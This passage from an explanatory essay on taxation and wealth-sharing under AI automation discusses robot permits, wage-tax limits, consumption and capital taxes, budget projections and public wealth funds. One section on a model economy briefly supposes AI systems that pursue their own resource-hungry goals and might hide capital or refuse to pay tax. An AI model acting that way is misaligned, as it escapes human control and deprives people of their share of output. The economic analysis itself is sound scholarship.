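A limit on the number of robots has an advantage over a tax when machines are getting cheaper. A fixed percentage tax allows more robots every time their cost falls, whereas under a limit, cheaper robots only make the permits more expensive. Growiec and colleagues add that permits are harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because the government sells them before anyone builds the robot. They assume close monitoring of the zones. Bogenschneider, however, ranks tradeable permits among the easiest schemes to avoid in his preliminary ratings.

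Even this plan would not preserve most jobs. If a robot worked 8,000 hours a year for five years, a $200,000 permit would add $5 to its hourly cost. A robot that otherwise cost $3 an hour would cost $8, and a person doing the same work could not charge much more than that. If robots worked as fast as people, 80 million of them would do more than twice as much work as all employed Americans do now. The commentary's author thinks $200,000 is too low given the plan's other assumptions, and expects the limit on robots to slow economic growth significantly. A much lower limit would protect more jobs but reduce output further.

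The claim that automation will proceed regardless of taxes therefore assumes that the main AI powers will not make such an agreement, or will not keep it. This assumption may well be right. According to the commentary, the limit on robots is the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A country would also gain more by cheating as machines became cheaper, and better software would let it do more with a few hidden chips.

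But voters may be more willing to give up cheap output than the argument implies. In the November 2026 American elections, they favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Those votes were about having a data centre nearby, though, and a worldwide limit on machines would require a much larger sacrifice.

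## Where governments would find revenue as wages shrink

Even if taxes did little to stop automation, they would still affect who receives the income from it. Governments would notice falling wages early, because most of their revenue comes from people's work. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* estimates that taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue. Korinek and Lockwood put the figure at about three-quarters, though they count retirement income along with wages. Payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of federal revenue. The individual income tax brings in about 49 percent, and only about a fifth of that comes from business and investment income. In 1950, businesses and individuals each paid about half of federal taxes.

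The United Kingdom relies somewhat less on taxing work than the United States does. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from the OBR, the official budget forecaster, projects that income tax and National Insurance, the British payroll tax, will raise about 18½ percent of GDP. That is roughly 45 percent of non-interest government receipts, though some of it comes from pensions and rent. Value-added tax (VAT), which has no US federal equivalent, raises another 7 percent of GDP. If wages collapsed, the United Kingdom would therefore keep a larger share of its tax revenue than the United States, as long as people still had money to spend.

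*The Economist* has calculated the effect of a ten-percentage-point fall in labour's share of national income, in an article published by Hindustan Times as *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*. Australia and South Korea, which tax capital relatively heavily, would lose little tax revenue. Italy would be the worst hit of the big countries. It would collect $90 billion a year less in tax and need another $200 billion a year to replace lost earnings, which together equal about a tenth of its GDP.

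### The usual advice

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which taxes should replace those on work. They begin with what most tax economists would advise today, which is to raise most revenue from earnings and general consumption. The balance between the two matters little. Rates should rise with income, but not so far that the harm from discouraging work outweighs the gain from redistribution.

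Governments should also tax most goods at the same rate. Under fairly general conditions, a progressive tax on earnings can redistribute as much as taxing yachts more than bread would, while distorting people's choices less. Taxes on pollution and land are worthwhile but can raise only limited sums.

Finally, governments should avoid taxing the normal return to capital, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. Such a tax penalises people for spending their money later. If savings earn 5 percent a year and the government takes a fifth of that return, a saved dollar buys about 1 percent less after one year than it would untaxed, 17 percent less after 20 years and 32 percent less after 40. A tax on rent, the profit above the normal return, does not discourage investment. Some economists disagree with exempting the normal return, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who recommend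 taxing capital income without that exemption.

In this account, the main harm that limits taxation is that it leads people to work less. If hardly anyone earned much from work, that harm would hardly matter, but taxing wages would also raise little revenue.

### When people earn little from work

Korinek and Lockwood divide the change into two stages. In stage 1, machines do most of the work, but people still own the machines and consume their output. They first show that there is a limit to how much money a tax on wages can raise in this stage.

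Suppose a government charges a flat tax t on wages, and call labour's share of output s. The revenue is then t × s of everything the economy produces. Raising t makes people work less, by an amount that depends on e, which measures how strongly hours respond to take-home pay. Total wages fall by less than hours do, because an hour of work becomes more valuable when there are fewer of them. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, total wages are proportional to (1 − t)^(e × s). The tax rate that raises the most money is therefore 1 / (1 + e × s), and the most that the government can collect is:

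highest revenue ÷ output = s / (1 + e × s)

The table takes e to be one half.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

As labour's share of GDP approaches zero, so does the revenue from taxing wages. All American taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP. With these numbers, a wage tax alone could not raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29 percent, even at a rate that most voters would reject.

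Revenue from wage taxes need not fall in dollars. In the earlier example, people worked 100 hours at $50 an hour, and output grew from $10,000 to $50 million while wages stayed the same. A 50 percent tax on those wages would raise $2,500 throughout, which is 25 percent of output at the start and 0.005 percent at the end. If the government only had to pay for what it bought before, $2,500 might be enough. But if citizens had lost most of their income, the government would want to support them, and American wages came to $16 trillion last year, more than three times federal revenue.

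### Why a consumption tax could replace the tax on wages

Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend taxing consumption in stage 1 because a consumption tax at a constant rate has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A consumption tax at rate c is equivalent to taxing both at rate c / (1 + c).

Suppose someone has $60,000 in savings, earns $40,000 and spends all $100,000. With a 25 percent consumption tax, that money buys $80,000 of goods, and the other $20,000 goes to the government. If the government instead took 20 percent of the savings and 20 percent of the earnings, the person would have $48,000 and $32,000 left, which would also buy $80,000 of goods.

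The equivalence still holds if the person waits a year to spend the money. At 5 percent interest, the $60,000 grows to $63,000, which buys $50,400 of goods with the consumption tax. The $48,000 left after a 20 percent levy also grows to $50,400. Unlike a tax on the return to savings, neither method reduces the 5 percent gain from waiting.

When wages disappear, a consumption tax no longer falls on them, but it still falls on existing wealth. Introducing the tax is partly a levy on that wealth, because it reduces what the wealth can buy. Nobody can avoid this levy by saving less, because the wealth already exists. A direct levy on wealth would have the same effect, but people would regard it as expropriation and might fear that the government would repeat it.

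In theory, a consumption tax could redistribute almost without limit. For example, suppose one person owns all $1,000 of the consumer goods made in an economy of ten people. The government taxes consumption and divides the revenue equally among the ten.

| Consumption tax | Goods for each of the nine others | Goods for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 25% | $20 | $820 |
| 100% | $50 | $550 |
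| 900% | $90 | $190 |

As the rate rises, everyone's consumption approaches $100. Real governments could not go nearly so far, because people would buy on the black market or do more for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand because the tax has made dishwashers expensive. They conclude that governments might have to give up the uniform rate and tax goods used in untaxed activities at higher rates. If the highest workable consumption tax still left too much inequality, some tax on the normal return to capital would also be worthwhile.

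At less extreme levels, consumption taxes could supply the revenue. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) includes a federal VAT among its ways to replace lost wage taxes. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing every American tax with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, compared with about 31 percent for a single tax on personal income. These estimates describe today's economy, where people spend about two-thirds of their income. If income shifted to a few rich owners who saved most of it, raising the same revenue would require a higher consumption tax rate.

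Because this plan taxes consumption, Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from a token tax. When a factory uses tokens to schedule its machines, their cost becomes part of the product's price. The consumption tax already covers that price, so taxing the tokens too would tax the customer twice. They would collect the token tax through a VAT, which lets businesses reclaim the tax they pay on their purchases, and would treat the services of a household robot the same way.

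Taxing final users' spending on AI would raise modest sums. *The Economist* estimates that American consumers and businesses spend about $700 billion a year on building and running AI models. Even if a 100 percent tax on all of this caused no fall in spending, it would raise only as much as a 4.4 percent tax on wages, and final users account for just part of that spending. Most of the revenue in stage 1 would have to come from general consumption taxes.

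### When AI systems keep the income

A consumption tax raises money only when somebody consumes. In stage 2, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and also use much of it, for example to build more data centres and power plants. Korinek and Lockwood suggest this could happen because the AI systems pursue goals of their own that require ever more resources, or because a handful of people own the whole industry, already have everything they want to buy, and reinvest the rest of their income.

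As wages shrink, a tax on capital becomes the main way for people who own little capital to get a share of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting from a growing tree. Taking too much shrinks the tree and leaves poor harvests later, while taking too little makes people go without now for the sake of descendants who will be far richer.

In this model, the AI systems own all the capital. Each year they spend a fixed share of it on their own purposes, the government takes a fraction of the rest as tax, and they reinvest what remains. People have no other income, so they consume what the tax raises. For example, the capital left after the AI systems' own spending might be $1,000 in the first year and grow 20 percent a year without a tax.

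| Tax each year | People receive in the first year | 20 years later | 50 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $40 | $680 | $47,000 |
| 11% | $110 | $410 | $3,000 |
| 50% | $500 | 2 cents | almost nothing |

The best tax rate is lower when people care more about future consumption. Let β be the value that people put on consumption next year relative to the same consumption this year. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax rate is 1 − β, the rate at which people discount the future. A common estimate of this rate is about 4 percent a year, which makes β about 0.96 and the best tax about 4 percent.

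Because the tax applies to the whole stock of capital, a 4 percent rate takes about a quarter of a year's growth if the stock would otherwise grow 20 percent.

The match with the discount rate depends on a particular assumption about wellbeing, that a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are. Under this assumption, the speed of growth doesn't affect the best rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer and therefore less in need of the money, and these two effects cancel exactly. Korinek and Lockwood also give a more general formula:

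best tax = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1)

Here G is the factor by which the capital would grow in a year without the tax, and σ measures how willing people are to postpone consumption. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − β. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 the most realistic. With σ at one half and growth of 20 percent a year, the best tax is about 11 percent. If an intelligence explosion let the capital double every year, the best tax would be about 31 percent. The 4 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the scenario that makes stage 2 most likely.

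The result also depends on giving no weight to the AI systems' own wellbeing and treating everyone else as a single average person, so it can't be used to decide how to divide the money. It assumes that the AI systems spend the same share on their own goals whatever the tax, and that they neither hide their capital nor refuse to pay. A risk of losing the power to tax would have the same effect as impatience. If the government had a 10 percent chance each year of losing that power, β would in effect fall from 0.96 to 0.864, and the best rate in the simple version of the model would rise from 4 to about 14 percent.

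Today's corporate tax would be a natural starting point, since it already applies to entities that are not people. But it mostly exempts the normal return, so an AI company that reinvested everything and deducted the cost at once could report almost no profit and pay almost no tax. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax the accumulation of resources itself. They reject taxes on compute and robots as revenue sources in stage 1 but consider them suitable in stage 2. The taxes would then serve to collect part of what the machines produce, since few human jobs would be left to protect.

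### What budget projections assume about work

Most published projections stop well short of either stage and differ mainly in how much work they expect people to lose. In the most optimistic, *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income or Destroy the Tax Base* (2026), ITIF expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as they have before, and notes that labour's share of American income stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023.

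ITIF also calculates that the labour share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in the first year for federal revenue to drop below its present level of about $4.7 trillion. Because economic growth raises revenue every year, that threshold falls to 47 percent in the second year and roughly 21 percent by the tenth. ITIF calls such a decline close to implausible.

The calculation is cautious in assuming that the government collects no extra tax when income moves from workers to owners. But its growth rate of a little over 4 percent a year must include inflation, since the American economy grew only about 2 percent a year in real terms over the period that ITIF used. At 2 percent growth, a fall in the labour share to about 39 percent after ten years would be enough for revenue to lose buying power. ITIF also compares revenue with its present level, not with what the government would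 need to spend.

This is a reasonable case against rewriting the tax code for ordinary technological change, but it doesn't address a world in which machines also take the new jobs. By ITIF's own arithmetic, if wages disappeared and other taxes kept bringing in the same share of GDP, revenue would be as high as before once the economy was about 2.3 times as large. An intelligence explosion might produce that much growth, but the government would then need more money to support people without wages.

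Projections for the next few years already show a smaller shift. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* summarises work by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn at Yale's Budget Lab. In their scenario of rapid AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion higher than the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's official forecaster, expects. The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, but income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly.

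Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a rapid scenario in which GDP grows 3.3 percent a year. In a slower scenario, revenue in 2030 barely changes. Even $216 billion would cover only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the CBO forecasts for that year.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks 30 years ahead. It starts from the CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent, and adds four scenarios for AI's effects. The second column of the table shows the extra yearly growth in productivity, meaning how much businesses produce with a given amount of labour and capital.

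| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | About 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% |

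AI improves the budget in every scenario, but debt still ends up well above its present level. Very little of the improvement comes from taxes. In the first scenario, debt is 39 points lower, with 30 of those points coming from federal spending that grows more slowly than the economy and only two from extra revenue. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement "may prove at least partly illusory", because past governments have usually let most kinds of spending keep pace with GDP.

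The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second, yet debt falls by the same amount. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects about 15 percent of the additional capital income, compared with an average tax rate of about 26 percent on the richest fifth of households. If the extra income went to both labour and capital and were taxed at that higher rate, debt would fall to about 81 percent of GDP, below today's level. Even this scenario leaves the great majority of people in work, so it is far from stage 1.

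Other estimates also find that the kind of growth matters. Harris, Overcash and Mehrotra conclude in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* that effects specific to AI could cancel more than half the budget benefit of an ordinary rise in productivity. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulates an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under six scenarios. Revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower, and the loss reaches 28 percent including the cost of supporting displaced workers.

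RAND finds that if 10 percent of jobs were lost, the effect on tax revenue would depend on what AI companies charge and whether displaced workers find new jobs. If a few companies charge monopoly prices and the workers find new jobs, business taxes rise by 0.8 percent of GDP and total revenue goes up. If the workers don't find new jobs, taxes on labour fall by 1.5 percent of GDP and business taxes rise by only 0.2 percent. Losing highly paid jobs would reduce revenue the most, because income tax from the top tenth of earners provides about a third of all federal revenue.

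Only Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, consider the case in which AI replaces all human work, the scenario closest to the argument that taxes stop mattering. If monopolists own the AI, most of the money that used to pay wages becomes profit. The government could then make up the lost revenue, but it would have to roughly double corporate tax rates to match the rates on labour.

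If AI is cheap and many companies offer it, competition pushes prices down and leaves little profit to tax. Customers get the benefit instead. The government could still tax them through a consumption tax, but the tax would bring in fewer dollars because goods would be cheaper. Those dollars would buy more, so the government could provide the same services. But its existing debts would stay the same in dollars. If prices halved while the country produced the same amount, a debt of 101 percent of GDP would become 202 percent.

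## Taxing capital and sharing its ownership

Governments could replace the revenue they now raise from wages and still leave nearly all the machines in a few hands. People who earned little from work would depend on what they owned or on what the government gave them, and ownership is much less equal than pay. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorer half of American households own 1 percent of those shares.

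Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make this inequality grow indefinitely unless governments taxed capital worldwide, at rates that rose with a person's wealth.

### Why wealth might keep concentrating

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich people save more and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labour were complements. Machines needed workers to operate them, so as owners bought more machines, each machine earned less and each worker earned more, which limited the growth of inequality. They cite a review of 77 studies that supports this view, at least for the United States.

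Machines that need no workers would end the correction. One more robot would be nearly as useful as the last, because no shortage of people would leave it idle, and owners could go on accumulating without driving down their own returns. Almost all income would eventually go to them. (Wages need not fall for this to happen, as Restrepo's model shows.)

The next premise is that the richest owners' wealth would grow faster than everybody else's. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which do not help build or run robots. Small investors also cannot easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen to 19 percent, from 8 percent in 2000.

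Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two people each own $100 of capital that earns 20 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of the income and the other reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 percent a year. After 50 years the first has about $393,000 and the second about $11,700. Taxing both fortunes at the same yearly rate would still leave the first 33 times as large as the second. A yearly tax of 6.8 percent on the larger fortune alone would make both grow at 10 percent, so the tax has to be progressive to stop the gap from widening.

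The final premise is that nothing breaks up the great fortunes. Today new entrepreneurs overtake old families, and heirs spend what they inherit. If AI systems founded the new companies, the owners of those systems would keep the gains. Trammell and Patel also expect more families to put their wealth in trusts that heirs cannot quickly spend. This premise is the most speculative because it concerns how families and lawmakers will behave over several generations.

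They call a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to limit inequality, but they qualify this in their notes to the essay. They accept that a consumption tax could also even out how much people can spend, but it would not stop ownership from concentrating. They want ownership to be widespread because it brings power as well as income.

They would also tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. People seem to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, so an inheritance tax probably discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do. Taxes on natural resources would not be enough, since those resources account for no more than about 5 percent of income.

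### When workers pay a tax on capital

Brian Albrecht, who also opposes a compute tax, thinks this argument skips the long period in which people still work. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he distinguishes a capital share that rises to 60 or 70 percent from one that approaches 100 percent. If people's work keeps some value, capital's share can approach 100 percent only if owners keep accumulating capital forever. They will do that only while a new machine earns more each year than the value it loses plus the 3 to 5 percent return that savers want for waiting.

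Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value each year as better models replace it. A machine would then have to earn more than 33 percent a year to be worth buying, however many others already existed. This probably overstates the obstacle to investment, because an old chip still does as much work after a better one comes out, and the progress that lowers its price also lets each new dollar buy more computing, which makes 33 percent easier to earn.

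His stronger objection is about who pays the tax. Suppose savers will supply any amount of capital that earns 5 percent after tax. Workers and machines make each other more productive, and an economy produces $150, of which workers get $100 and owners $50. The government then takes half of all capital income. Savers stop replacing worn-out machines until the remaining ones, now scarcer, earn 10 percent before tax. With the standard formula for output (without land, and with exponents of two-thirds on labour and one-third on capital), the number of machines falls by 65 percent and wages fall to $71. The tax raises only about $18, so workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all of it.

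Now suppose machines can do all the work and earn 20 percent a year however many there are. People's wages total $1, which is what it would cost to have machines do their work. The same tax cuts the owners' return to 10 percent. Owners can't pass the tax on, because having fewer machines no longer raises the return on each one. Wages stay the same because they don't depend on the number of machines.

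| | People and machines are complements | Machines do everything |
|---|---|---|
| Return before tax | Rises from 5% to 10% | Stays at 20% |
| Return after tax | Stays at 5% | Falls from 20% to 10% |
| Total wages | Fall from $100 to $71 | Stay at $1 |
| Number of machines | Falls by 65% | Grows more slowly |

Slower growth is still a serious drawback. If owners reinvest half of what the tax leaves them, the stock of machines grows by 5 percent a year instead of 10, and after 50 years it is about a tenth of the size it would otherwise have been. Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with harvesting a growing tree is about the same trade-off. If the tax took more than 75 percent, owners would earn less than the 5 percent they want and would stop investing.

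So each side is right about a different period. While most people live on wages, a heavy tax on capital could leave them poorer by lowering those wages, though less so than in this example if savers would accept a return of a little under 5 percent. Once people earn almost nothing from work, lower wages would hardly affect them.

Taxing the profits of AI companies also works better as AI improves. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which a monopoly sells AI that replaces some workers, while others, such as doctors and software engineers, keep their jobs. At first the monopoly's profits are too small to compensate the people whose wages fall, so the government must also tax the rising wages of workers who help to build AI. Later, the profits become large enough to fund all the compensation.

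### Capital flight

Automation would make it easier for owners to escape a national tax. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their new machines in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent a year, this would take a year at most. Factories that need no workers could also operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

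Albrecht points out that even if every country charged the same tax, savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. A worldwide agreement would probably also be harder to enforce than it would be today. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few people, so larger countries can punish them without much harm to themselves. Trammell and Patel warn that when growth depends only on capital, the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow all the others and no longer be deterred by their sanctions.

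Governments have started with a 15 percent minimum tax, designed by the OECD, on the profits of large multinational companies. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes gradually raising the minimum for the most profitable companies, and roughly estimates that a 25 percent rate would raise at least $400 billion more a year. But the minimum tax is going ahead without American multinationals, which include most of the leading AI companies. A profit tax that exempts the normal return would also let wealth concentrate in the way Trammell and Patel describe, because big savers can increase their share of wealth through normal returns alone.

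### Which capital would earn the income

A tax on the wrong kind of capital would raise little. In a September 2026 survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues use a simple model to work out which kind would matter. Output Y depends on physical capital K, which includes chips and robots, and on cognitive work S, which people (H) or AI software (AI) can do:

Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

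K and S are complements. Moving boxes in a warehouse, for example, takes both a robot and instructions for it. One formula that fits their assumptions is Y = 2 × K × S / (K + S). The table assumes a competitive market, keeps K at 100 and increases S, the amount of cognitive work.

| Cognitive work | Output | Share of income paid to owners of physical capital |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 180 | 90% |
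| 9,900 | 198 | 99% |

Multiplying the cognitive work by 99 less than doubles output, because the economy runs short of machines to carry out the instructions. In the last row, doubling the number of machines would nearly double output.

AI's effect on wages depends on what it can do. If AI remains a tool that people have to direct, human thinking is the scarce part of S, and workers keep a stable share of income. If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, workers move to the remaining ones. The owners of AI software may gain a larger share of income for a while, but that share shrinks again as the tasks that need people limit total output.

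If AI can do every essential task, S can grow as fast as companies can copy software. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero. Software's share does too, possibly after a temporary surge. Nearly all income goes to the owners of compute and robots, so a token tax would matter little by then.

This result depends on software being cheap and plentiful. If only a few companies had the best AI, they might still charge high prices for it. The survey leaves out market power and saving decisions, so it shows whether each policy would raise or lower inequality but not by how much. It also assumes that capital stays as unequally distributed as it is today, whereas Trammell and Patel expect its ownership to become more unequal.

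### Cash or shares

Two policies do best in the survey once AI can do everything. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share in productive assets. Universal basic income gives everyone a regular cash payment, and it reduces inequality about as much if the government funds it by taxing capital.

Taxing capital income and sharing ownership of capital can, in principle, give identical results. Suppose capital earns $1,000 a year in an economy of ten people, and one person owns all of it. If the government takes 30 percent of this income and divides it equally among the ten, the owner ends up with $730 and the others with $30 each. If it instead divides 30 percent of the shares equally, everyone receives the same amounts as dividends.

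Growiec and colleagues prefer shares to cash payments for practical reasons. A cash payment shrinks relative to output unless somebody keeps raising it. In an economy growing by 20 percent a year, a payment of $10,000 would have to rise to about $383,000 over 20 years to remain the same fraction of output. They expect the owners of capital to lobby against such increases, and to hide income or move it abroad. Dividends grow with the capital without any new vote.

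However, people must not be able to sell their shares. Those short of money would be tempted to sell, and after enough sales ownership would be as concentrated as before.

The other policies in the survey are weaker or less certain. A consumption tax reduces inequality less than a capital tax because it falls on everyone's spending, including spending from wages. Permits for robots and compute work much like a capital tax. If a country imports its AI and robots, much of the income from them goes to foreign owners, whom its government may struggle to tax.

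Giving everyone an equal share of all capital would amount to public ownership of the whole economy. Trammell and Patel note that this would not require central planning, because competing AI managers could run the companies. They still prefer private property, mainly because it could spread power more widely.

### How the public could acquire a share

A government can wait to tax capital until the income appears, provided it can still collect the tax then. Shared ownership is easier to arrange early, while the shares are cheaper, but someone has to pay for them or give them up.

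Norway and Alaska built their public investment funds, often called sovereign wealth funds, from oil revenue. A country without a similar surplus would have to borrow or tax to buy shares. The US government already borrows about $2 trillion a year, and a fund built with more debt would profit only if the shares earned more than the interest.

Senator Bernie Sanders has instead introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest American AI companies, to be paid in shares. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual dividend of 5 percent could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

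Those payments would total $350 billion, about 2 percent of what Americans now earn in wages. The fund would have to grow about 46-fold before a 5 percent dividend could replace those wages. It would also hold shares only in companies that were large when the tax took effect, although Trammell and Patel expect start-ups, including some not yet founded, to grow fastest. If investors expected the government to repeat the tax, they would invest less.

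Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as dividends. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's shares to block decisions it considered harmful. The Washington Examiner calls the commission's influence "sweeping" in *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. Kalash (2026) suggests in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that governments could take small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing, contracts or energy support. This would avoid concentrating power in a commission, but the public would have no say in what the companies did.

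OpenAI itself proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments, but OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Kalash mentions reports that OpenAI has also discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned part of an AI company would have a reason to protect the company's profits.

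A company can also adopt a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinary gains. Anthropic made a similar commitment in October 2026, when it pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund could receive another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the one before, a tenfold increase in value would bring the fund's stake to 15 percent.

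Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* puts Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, so the first 5 percent would be worth nearly $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. Anthropic had not decided who would receive the money, and the additional shares depend on its board. Such a promise needs no new law, but the public cannot enforce it, and companies that make no promise keep their gains.

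Growiec and colleagues describe a broader scheme in which every large company would transfer some of its stock to a public fund, which would issue an equal number of "supershares" to each person. The amount of stock transferred could depend on the company's sales in the country, so moving its factories abroad would not reduce it. The scheme would cover companies well beyond the AI industry, but governments would need a law they could enforce against foreign firms as well as domestic ones.

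### Whether abundance would be enough

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people far better off even as their wages collapse. They consider a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They also expect even small investments to grow enough to pay for a comfortable retirement.

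Supporting people who lost their wages would cost little compared with output. American wages are about half of GDP today, so replacing them in an economy ten times as large would take about 5 percent of output. But tax revenue would not automatically rise in proportion to output, because most of it now comes from taxing people's work. The government would first have to tax the owners of the machines, or own some of the machines itself.

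Barnett and colleagues compare the future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive pensions worth at least $5,700 a month. Qatari citizens live well because the law entitles them to part of the country's wealth, but migrants cannot get most welfare benefits. The comparison therefore shows how well people with a legal claim to wealth could live, and what could happen to people without one.

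Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing might starve, but they think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies. Social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent, and they expect it to keep rising. They also cite evidence that wealthy donors have little power over elections and laws. That evidence comes from a period when governments depended on people's work for most of their revenue, so it may be a poor guide to a time when governments no longer depend on it.

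Most people do not live in rich democracies. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones because investors brought in modern equipment that made their plentiful, underused labour much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace that labour, leaving each country's relative income roughly proportional to the capital it started with. An American wealth fund would pay nothing to a garment worker in Bangladesh, and her government could not tax a data centre in Texas. Windfall Trust proposes letting countries tax a larger part of the biggest companies' profits according to where their customers are, but this would raise little in countries where people had lost their wages and could afford almost nothing.

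## Which human jobs could persist, and how many

People who argue that taxes would stop mattering accept that humans could keep some jobs after machines can do everything more cheaply. The usual examples are judges and soldiers. How reassuring this is depends on how many people such jobs could employ and whether the reasons for keeping them human would last.

### Why a job might stay human

People might still hold jobs that machines could do because the machines' time is worth more elsewhere, buyers want a person, the law requires one, or people refuse to give machines power over them.

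A violin repairer might be protected from automation for years. Every damaged violin needs different work, and too few people own violins for a company to recover the cost of designing a repair robot. The company would sooner build robots for warehouses. But this protection lasts only while robots and compute are scarce. A general-purpose robot could learn violin repair from software, which could be copied to other robots at almost no cost.

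In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) calculate how soon a worker's pay could fall below the cost of living, whatever the worker's comparative advantage. In one example, a machine that can replace a unit of labour in its hardest use costs $1 billion, keeping the worker alive costs $1,000, and the machine's cost halves every two years. After about 40 years, the machine costs less than keeping the worker alive. If its cost fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found for AI benchmarks, this would take about five and a half years.

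Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs in which buyers want a person, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. These jobs survive only if buyers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine's record is as good or better, and have enough income to pay. Even priests might be replaced, because a robot with more emotional intelligence than any human priest might play the part perfectly, or slightly imperfectly so that nobody noticed it was a robot.

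In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the first two conditions with real money. Participants improved simple computer games by giving three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, an AI wrote a single instruction to the same agent and never tried out the result. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play each new game for at least a minute instead of the basic version. They offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's designs and 37 cents for the amateurs'. Games by professionals in creative industries also did worse than the AI's.

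Buyers who weren't told whether a person or an AI had designed a game guessed "human" about as often for the AI's games as for people's. Telling buyers made no measurable difference to the AI's advantage, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did, even though those who were told later remembered the designer correctly for 93 percent of the games.

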